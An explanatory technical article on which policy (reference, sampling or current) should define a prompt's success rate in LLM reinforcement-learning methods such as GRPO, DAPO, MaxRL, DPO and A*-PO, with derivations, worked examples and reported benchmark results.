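# Which policy defines prompt difficulty when training signals depend on it

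## What a prompt's success rate is and where training uses it

In large language model training, a prompt's difficulty usually means how often a model answers it correctly. Developers take a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition mathematics problem, have the model write several responses, and count the correct ones. Many training methods use that count to decide which questions the model trains on, how large an update each question produces, or how far the model may drift from where it started.

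The count depends on both the question and the model. A problem that a small model solves one time in ten may be trivial for a larger one, and a problem that was hard at the start of training may be easy by the end. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that difficulty "depends on the actor facing the task". A training run usually involves several such actors (the initial model, the copy that wrote the latest responses, and the current model), so anyone designing a method that uses a prompt's difficulty has to choose which one defines it.

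### Policies, rewards and success rates

A prompt, $x$, is the text of a task. A policy, $\pi$, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the response $y$ given $x$. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each conditional on everything before it.

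The reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. An answer key or a test program usually determines whether the response is correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a family of models, gives a practical reason for using such checks: training a second model to score responses instead would add noise that could overwhelm the training signal.

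The success rate of a policy on a prompt is then

$$p_\pi(x) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y) = 1\big].$$

With a 0-or-1 reward, the success rate is also the expected reward. It can only be estimated from a pass rate, which is the fraction of correct responses in a finite sample. Small samples give rough estimates. For example, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 yields no correct response in eight attempts about 43% of the time.

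### The settings are part of the policy

A policy depends on more than the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution over responses also depends on the text wrapped around the question, the maximum response length, and the temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens (at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one). Changing any of these can change the success rate.

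The text wrapped around a problem can greatly change a model's success rate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B weights scored with different templates on the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark at temperature 0. The model scored 69.0% with the bare question and no template, 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template, and 0.0% with a template borrowed from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Difficulty labels based on the R1 template would have marked every problem as impossible.

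To a lesser extent, a tight length limit can also make easy problems look hard, because a response that runs out of room before it reaches an answer counts as a failure. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *POPE*, and they let responses run to 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems were hard for their starting model.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that a single model's accuracy shifted by up to 15%. Some of that is probably noise, since one of the benchmarks has only thirty problems, but other work also finds large effects in both directions. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), which tests whether models can write out a tree-structured expression and recover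 it, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut Phi-4's accuracy from 35.7% to 13.9%. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), the accuracy of a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B rose from 60.6% at temperature 0 to 65.0% at 0.6, while the share of responses stuck in loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%.

These are averages over whole benchmarks, which can hide changes on particular prompts, so a stable average is weak evidence that each prompt's difficulty is stable. As temperature rose, Phi-4's accuracy on the more deeply nested expressions fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while its accuracy on shallow ones stayed between 53% and 63%, so the gap between easy and hard items widened. In *ClosureBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 960 items, going from temperature 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than one point for four models, yet on the benchmark's "core switch" measure DeepSeek Flash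 lost 9.55 points and DeepSeek Pro lost 16.32.

A difficulty label made at temperature 0 with a 3,000-token limit therefore describes a different policy from one that samples at temperature 1 with a 30,000-token limit, even if the weights are identical. From here on, "policy" means the weights together with these settings.

### Training on the reward

The most direct way to raise a success rate is policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, the checker scores it, and the update makes that response more likely in proportion to its score. This works because the gradient of the success rate, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, is an average over the policy's own responses:

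$$\nabla p_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

An update estimated from a few responses is noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward before the update. The difference, $A = R - b$, is the advantage of the response. As long as $b$ does not depend on the response, subtracting it changes how much the updates vary but not their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ under the policy is zero, and so is $b$ times that average. A natural baseline is the expected reward, which here is the success rate. If that is 0.6, a correct response has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.6.

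The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a simpler device, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response's advantage is

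$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's pass rate, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. With five correct out of eight, the figures are +0.77 and −1.29. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so only a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect responses, provides a reward signal. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that groups of eight are mixed 99.2% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, and 33.7% of the time at 0.05 or 0.95.

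The policy that generates a group of responses may differ from the policy being updated. GRPO samples responses from a saved copy of the model, the sampling policy, and the model being trained, the current policy, may take several steps before new responses are sampled. GRPO corrects for this gap by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy. It clips that ratio near 1 to limit how much one batch can change the model. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the model took one step per batch, so the gap barely arose. The runs in *POPE* generate responses and update the model asynchronously, so the sampling policy can fall behind the current policy, a lag usually called staleness.

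Many methods involve a further model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a frozen copy, usually the starting checkpoint, and training charges a penalty for leaving it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. The optimal policy, which maximises this objective, has $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. For a 0-or-1 reward, its odds of success are $e^{1/\beta}$ times those of the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reference success rate of 0.1 becomes 0.45.

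Some runs omit the penalty. Its original purpose was largely to keep the model close to the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate, and Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker removes that concern. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Some runs that keep it update the reference model during training. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round.

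Preference training reaches the same penalised objective without sampling during training. Its data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$, with a label that says $y_w$ is better. For a task with a checkable answer, one correct and one incorrect response make a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known method, DPO, by running the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

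$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss that involves only probabilities a computer can evaluate:

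$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $s_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the response $y$ is under the current policy than under the reference.

The DPO loss depends on how the current policy has shifted relative to the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if the reference already heavily favours $y_w$, the current policy has to improve on those odds to reduce the loss. In the original recipe, the reference policy also generates the response pairs. In practice, people often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model, so a DPO run can involve a separate sampling policy.

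### One prompt, three success rates

Suppose a prompt has a success rate of 0.1 under the reference policy, 0.4 under the policy that sampled the latest batch of responses, and 0.6 under the current policy. The model started training at 0.1, had reached 0.4 when its weights were copied to the sampler, and has since improved to 0.6. The gap of 0.2 between the sampling policy and the current policy keeps the arithmetic simple. It would be large in a run that generates new responses at every step, but it is more plausible in one that reuses old responses.

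Training can use a success rate in four places. The most familiar is the baseline, where a correct response to this prompt has an advantage of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which success rate we subtract.

A success rate can also set the weight of the whole prompt relative to others. GRPO does this through its division by the standard deviation, which for 0-or-1 rewards is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves have a small standard deviation and so get larger updates whenever they produce a mixed group, an effect that Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. (The general name for a rule of this kind is a weight function, $w(p)$.)

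Training can also use success rates for selection, which means deciding whether to train on a prompt at all. Dynamic sampling, a widely used rule, generates responses to more prompts than the batch needs and keeps only the mixed groups. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, try to avoid generating those extra responses by predicting each prompt's success rate from its record earlier in the run. Selection can also happen once, before reinforcement learning begins. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), on software agents for mobile phones, draws eight responses per case from the reference policy and keeps cases with between 10% and 90% correct. Such a filter would discard the example prompt 43% of the time if the reference policy generated the eight responses, and less than 2% of the time if the current policy did.

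Finally, a success rate can set a coefficient inside the loss, separately for each prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, start from pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. They prove that maximising pass@k under the reference penalty has the same solution as the ordinary objective with $\beta$ replaced by

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

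where $p^*(x)$ is the success rate of the optimal policy, which they compute from the reference policy's success rate. Easy prompts get a larger coefficient and hence a stronger pull towards the reference. In their variant of DPO, $\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)$ simply takes the place of $\beta$ in the loss.

The table gives all four for the example prompt, with groups of eight, $\beta = 0.5$ and $k = 2$. The last row shows the formula's result when each number is used as the reference policy's success rate.

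| Use | Reference policy (0.1) | Sampling policy (0.4) | Current policy (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: advantage of a correct response | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight: one over the standard deviation | 3.33 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Selection: chance of a mixed group | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Coefficient in the loss | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.15 |

The weight and the chance of selection are each the same at 0.4 as at 0.6, because both formulas treat success and failure symmetrically and the two numbers are equally far from one half. The baseline and the coefficient differ in every column.

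Published methods disagree about which policy's success rate to use. *HTPO* (2026), which sorts prompts into hard and easy during training, bases difficulty on the current policy, the model that the update will change. Matrenok and colleagues measure the frozen reference policy once and reuse the result throughout, since its success rates stay fixed. A third option is the sampling policy, which wrote the responses that the checker scored. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, instead estimates a single difficulty for each question from the answers of many different models.

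## The case for the policy being trained

The most direct answer is to define a prompt's difficulty by how hard it is for the current policy. *HTPO* describes difficulty as "relative to the policy's current capabilities", so a trainer should estimate it during the run from the model's latest responses. With a 0-or-1 reward, the model learns nothing more from a problem it already solves every time, and a problem it never solves gives it no success to reinforce. Both cases depend only on how the current model performs, not on how an earlier checkpoint or another model would.

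*HTPO* draws 16 responses per prompt and labels the prompt hard if more than half are wrong. The label then changes which tokens are updated, and how strongly. On hard prompts, the method protects updates to tokens where the model was unsure, to encourage exploration. On easy prompts that the model got right, it skips some of those updates. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 36.0% on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition used as a benchmark. Treating every prompt as hard gave 33.7%, and treating every prompt as easy gave 33.6%. The baseline was 28.6%, so most of the gain came from the token rules, and only about two points came from labeling prompts by how hard they currently are for the model.

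### Mixed groups and dynamic sampling

In group methods such as GRPO, the case for the current policy is close to a matter of arithmetic. Only a mixed group produces a gradient, and a unanimous one contributes nothing. Suppose the policy has success rate $p$ and writes $G$ independent responses. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

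$$\Pr[\text{mixed}] = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With $G = 8$, this is 57% at $p = 0.1$, 99% at $p = 0.5$ and 57% again at $p = 0.9$. It drops fast as $p$ gets closer to 0 or 1, and is 8% at $p = 0.99$.

The $p$ in this formula is the success rate of the policy that generates the group. If the model solved a prompt half the time at the start of training and now solves it 99% of the time, the starting rate predicts that nearly every group will be mixed, but about twelve groups in thirteen will be all correct and provide no training signal.

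Unanimous groups are common on real data. The Big-Math dataset records how many of 64 responses from Llama-3.1-8B were correct on each of 215,608 mathematics problems. From these counts, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that 44% of groups of eight and 32% of groups of sixteen would be unanimous. These percentages are specific to Llama-3.1-8B, because a stronger model would produce fewer all-wrong groups and more all-correct ones on the same problems.

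*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that as the model improved, the share of prompts for which every sampled response was correct kept rising. An ordinary GRPO batch therefore held fewer useful prompts, and its gradient became noisier. The paper's dynamic sampling method draws 16 responses per prompt from a fresh copy of the current model and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with both correct and incorrect responses. It needs no separate estimate of difficulty, because the responses used to select prompts are also the ones the model learns from.

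Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, adding their techniques one at a time, and raised its AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50. Dynamic sampling, added last, gave the largest single gain, from 42 to 50. Since they tried only one order, some of those eight points may depend on the techniques already in place. Despite the extra sampling, the model reached the same score in less time and fewer training steps than without it.

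*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter neglects hard prompts. With 16 responses per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time survives only about 15% of the time, while one it solves 50% of the time almost always survives. The neglect comes from the fixed group size rather than the filter, since without the filter the same unanimous groups would stay in the batch and contribute nothing. *Reinforce-Ada* accordingly adapts the number of responses to each prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) modifies dynamic sampling so that rare correct responses to hard prompts get larger advantages. Online difficulty filtering and prompt curriculum learning go further in selecting prompts, and target those of medium difficulty for the current policy.

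A method that gets its baseline from somewhere other than the group can still learn from a unanimous group, so the formula above is not a law for all reinforcement learning. The current success rate matters there too, though. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over correct responses and $\bar s_-$ for the average over wrong ones. With $p$ as the baseline, correct responses occur with probability $p$ and have advantage $1-p$, while wrong ones occur with probability $1-p$ and have advantage $-p$. Adding the two gives

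$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

For a given contrast between right and wrong responses, the gradient of the success rate shrinks towards zero as the model approaches always failing or always succeeding.

### The success rate inside GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weights prompts by difficulty even when the trainer never computes a difficulty score. The exact weight follows from the advantage formula. Let $q$ be the group's pass rate, so that the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The two possible advantages are

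$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

A rare success gets a large reward and a rare failure gets a large penalty.

To compare whole prompts, suppose the group is large enough that $q$ is close to $p$. Subtracting $p$ leaves the average update unchanged, and the denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so the average update is

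$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla p.$$

GRPO's weight function is therefore $w(p) = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is lowest, at 2, for a prompt the model solves half the time, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

Any update of the form $w(p)\nabla p$ is the gradient of some function $h(p)$ whose derivative is $w$. For GRPO, $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. (The derivative of $\arcsin u$ is $1/\sqrt{1-u^2}$. Setting $u = \sqrt p$ and applying the chain rule gives $1/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, and multiplying by 2 gives GRPO's weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.) Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, conclude that GRPO, leaving aside its clipping, in effect maximises the average of this arcsine function over prompts, whereas the plain policy gradient maximises the average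 success rate. Statisticians have long used the same transform to make the sampling noise of proportions roughly constant. On the transformed scale, going from 5% to 6% counts about 2.2 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

### Dr. GRPO, maximum likelihood and the general rule

Liu and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and uses only the reward minus the group mean. Including the response's own reward in that mean multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, but this factor is the same for every prompt, and adjusting the learning rate can offset it. So $w(p) = 1$, and a percentage point of improvement counts the same on every prompt.

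*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives hard prompts more weight than GRPO does. It starts from supervised learning, which maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to maximise $\log p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so a prompt with a 1% success rate would get a hundred times the weight of one with a 100% success rate.

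A finite group can't quite deliver that. The method, MaxRL, averages $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the correct responses only, and skips the prompt if there are none. When there is at least one, this average equals $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$ in expectation. With $T$ responses, at least one is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^T$, so the weight is

$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}.$$

With one response this is 1, the plain policy gradient. More responses bring it closer to $1/p$, but it never exceeds $T$. Sampling more therefore changes what MaxRL optimises as well as reducing the noise. (The version that the experiments use also subtracts a baseline, which lowers $T$ to one less than the number of responses.)

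The results favour MaxRL, especially when the model gets several attempts. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO's pass@k. In another test, where a small model trained on the same grade-school problems for up to 50 epochs, MaxRL improved more slowly at first. GRPO peaked at around epoch 10, and MaxRL overtook it at around epoch 30.

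All of these are cases of a more general result. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider any method that samples $M$ responses from the current policy and multiplies each one's gradient by a number that depends only on whether that response is correct and how many of the others are. Let $b_s$ be the multiplier for a correct response when $s$ of the other $M-1$ are correct, and $a_s$ the multiplier for a wrong one. For fixed $s$ the average update is $(b_s - a_s)\nabla p$, and $s$ follows a binomial distribution, so

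$$w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{M-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{M-1-s}.$$

Every such method performs gradient ascent on some function of the current success rate $p$, and the multipliers determine which function. Training only on the correct responses gives approximately $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives approximately the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. One can also choose the function first and then derive the multipliers from it.

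The exact formula also shows how much a small group limits the weight GRPO gives to very hard prompts. With eight responses and $p$ near zero, only the $s = 0$ term remains, and the weight levels off at $\sqrt 7$ (about 2.65), whereas the large-group formula goes to infinity. Bay and Yearick estimate the effect of group size for Big-Math, assuming that the contrast between right and wrong responses is equally large on every prompt. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the total gradient that goes to prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

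### Whether the difficulty bias is a flaw

Liu and colleagues regard GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts as a mistake. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still presents removing the division that produces this weight as a fix, on the grounds that the real information comes from prompts where attempts split evenly between success and failure.

*DisCO* (2025) also uses the term "difficulty bias", but for the opposite complaint, that GRPO pays too little attention to very easy and very hard questions. The gradient formula above shows that both descriptions are correct. GRPO's average update can be written as $\nabla p$ times $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at the extremes, or as the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest in the middle. Liu and colleagues want equal weight on gains in success rate, whereas *DisCO* argues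 for equal weight on the contrast, which amounts to $w(p) = 1/(p(1-p))$, the log-odds objective. The two proposed corrections therefore move GRPO in opposite directions.

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the second cure only to pass rates above 0.5. They worry about prompts that the model gets right more than half the time but hasn't mastered, because the multiplier on the contrast falls as the pass rate rises from 0.5 to 1. They rescale the advantages to keep the multiplier at 0.5 throughout that range. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, this raises $w$ from GRPO's 3.33 to 5.56, even further from the flat weight that Liu and colleagues recommend.

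Experiments have not settled which is better. Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO kept accuracy while making wrong answers much shorter, but they also removed a length normalisation, which is the more likely cause of the shorter answers. In the *MCPO* experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, reweighting alone raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 40.00% to 40.42%, which is one more correct answer out of 240 (eight responses to each of thirty problems). Most of the method's gain came from a separate penalty that stops the model drifting on prompts it has mastered. Bay and Yearick report a larger effect in their simulation, where the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so the prompts did not have to share the model's capacity. GRPO's steps are also at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's unless the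 learning rates compensate, so some of the gap may only reflect faster training.

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) makes this point about step size in general. It compares the weights $p^{-\gamma}$, which give the plain policy gradient at $\gamma = 0$, maximum likelihood at $\gamma = 1$, and further weightings above that, while holding the length of the update fixed. The best $\gamma$ then depends on the evaluation metric, on how readily each prompt's success rate responds to training, and on how noisy the estimates are. The paper supports this with derivations and a stylised example, without training runs, so it explains why the best $\gamma$ could vary but not by how much.

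Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of transform matters much in principle, and they see no reason to prefer any transform to the plain success rate. A model flexible enough to solve every training prompt would reach the same optimum under all of them, since every increasing function of $p$ is highest at $p = 1$. They allow that the transform can affect how training gets there, and real runs stop well before that optimum. Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat the transform as something to design. They show, for example, that multiplying GRPO's advantages by one minus the pass rate, a common way to emphasise hard prompts, is equivalent to adding a term to the objective that encourages the model to keep some probability on wrong responses.

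GRPO is biased in the statistical sense because its average update is not the gradient of the average success rate. This is a flaw only if the developer's goal is to raise the average success rate. A developer who cares about pass@k, or about problems the model can barely solve, has a reason to give prompts more weight as their success rate $p$ falls. GRPO's extra weight on prompts with success rates near 100% is harder to defend on those grounds, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that it contributes to the loss of variety in GRPO-trained models.

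### Weights from the wrong policy

All these weight functions take the current policy's success rate as input. The earlier example prompt shows what happens if a method uses another policy's success rate instead.

| Objective | $w(p)$ | Reference (0.1) | Sampling (0.4) | Current (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (Dr. GRPO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arcsine (GRPO, large groups) | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
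| MaxRL, $T = 8$ | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | 5.70 | 2.46 | 1.67 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 10 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Log-odds | $1/(p(1-p))$ | 11.11 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

Using the reference policy's pass rate would multiply the prompt's weight by 1.6 under GRPO, 3.4 under MaxRL and 6 under maximum likelihood. Dr. GRPO doesn't use this weight, so it would be unaffected. A lower learning rate would fix the problem if every prompt's weight rose by the same factor, but prompts improve at different speeds. If a second prompt also started at 0.1 and has not improved, MaxRL should give it 3.4 times the weight of the first, but with the reference policy's pass rates it would give both the same weight.

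Computing the weights from a frozen model also changes the objective. Each prompt's weight is then constant, so the method maximises a fixed weighted sum of success rates. The objective no longer includes the logarithm or arcsine, which was attractive because it reduced the emphasis on a prompt as the model learned to solve it.

Standard GRPO and MaxRL avoid this error because they compute the weight from the group they have just sampled. Even that group can be slightly out of date, as in the *HTPO* runs, which make four updates per batch of responses. By the fourth update, the failure rate describes the model as it was three updates earlier. The error is a greater risk for methods that store success rates or import them from elsewhere, which developers have good reasons to do.

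### Cost and drift

The main objection to using the current policy is that its success rate takes many responses to measure and keeps changing. The runs in *DAPO* use 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses per step, not counting the groups that the filter discards. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many responses as it used. Hard prompts need the most responses. By their calculation, a group needs 11 responses to produce 95% of the large-group gradient at $p = 0.5$, and 69 at $p = 0.05$. When groups are small, keeping only the mixed ones also biases the advantages, and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

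Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, accept that the current success rate is the right quantity but try to avoid sampling a group of responses to estimate it. They train a second model to predict, from the prompt alone, how likely the policy is to succeed, and use the prediction as the baseline for a single response. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 58.1% across five mathematics benchmarks, against 57.4% for GRPO with groups of eight, and reached GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster. With a smaller predictor of 1.5 billion parameters, the average was 58.6%. Group sampling is therefore avoidable, at least on these tasks. The predictor still has to keep up with a policy that changes at every step, because it learns from responses that earlier versions of the policy generated.

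It is harder to say how quickly the success rate changes. Liao and colleagues tracked prompts on which all 16 responses were correct, and these prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. When they tested the same prompts one step later, average accuracy had dropped to about 95%, which they attribute to the policy forgetting what it had mastered.

At least part of the drop is probably due to selection. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.95 scores 16 out of 16 about 44% of the time, so many prompts chosen for perfect scores were never at 100%. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, prompts with 16 correct out of 16 would have an average success rate of 17/18, or about 94%, even with no forgetting. Real success rates cluster closer to 0 and 1, which makes the expected drop from selection smaller. The penalty on drift in *MCPO* also reduced the drop, so some of the forgetting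 looks real. Sampling the unchanged policy a second time would have separated forgetting from selection.

Success rates certainly change over a whole run, since training is meant to raise them. Any measurement of difficulty for the current policy therefore starts to go out of date with the next update. A developer who wants to measure difficulty once, with enough responses to make it precise, and then keep using the result needs a model that does not change.

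## The case for a frozen reference model

A developer can reuse a frozen model's success rates in every run that starts from the same checkpoint. The rates can be measured in parallel before training begins, without computing gradients, and they give later measurements a fixed point of comparison. *Leftover Lunch* (2023), an early method for learning from a fixed set of responses, used the frozen reference policy's expected reward as its baseline, largely because an estimate for the current policy would need constant updating.

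There is also a theoretical argument for a frozen reference model. When training penalizes moving away from the reference policy, the reference success rate and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ together determine how well the best possible policy can do on each prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method, A\*-PO, based on this fact.

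### The optimal value of a prompt

For a single prompt, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy minus its penalty. Recall from the derivation of DPO that $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the reference policy's responses. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

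The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ is the optimal policy. The highest achievable score is therefore $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is called the optimal value:

$$V^*(x) = \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)\big].$$

Although $V^*$ describes the optimal policy, the expectation is over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate it before any training. With a 0-or-1 reward, $\exp(R/\beta)$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. If the reference policy's success rate is $p$, then

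$$V^*(x) = \beta\ln\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

The example prompt has a reference success rate of 0.1. If $\beta = 0.3$, then $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 28.0, the bracket is $0.9 + 2.80 = 3.70$, and $V^* = 0.3 \ln 3.70 \approx 0.39$. The optimal policy's success rate is $2.80/3.70$, or about 0.76.

$V^*$ is the optimal policy's success rate minus its penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Here the success rate is 0.757 and the penalty is 0.364, so $V^*$ is 0.393. The reference policy has a success rate of 0.1 and no penalty. $V^*$ can't be lower than the reference policy's success rate, because staying at the reference is always an option, or higher than the optimal policy's, because the penalty is never negative.

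### How A\*-PO uses it

The formula for the reward also gives a target for every response:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which for the example prompt is 0.607 for a correct response and −0.393 for a wrong one. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating shows that the optimal policy makes each correct response 7.57 times as likely as the reference does, and each wrong response 0.27 times as likely. This raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.757.

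A\*-PO has two stages. In the first, the reference policy writes $N$ responses to each training prompt (eight in the main experiments), and their pass rate replaces $p$ in the formula to give an estimate $\hat V^*$. In the second, the current policy writes one response per prompt, and the update reduces the squared error

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(R(x,y)-\hat V^*(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

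A single response is enough, without GRPO's group, because the baseline is already in storage. If $\hat V^*$ is exact, the optimal policy has zero error on every response, so it minimises the loss whichever policy wrote the responses. (OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), uses a similar loss but takes the expectation in $V^*$ under the sampling policy.)

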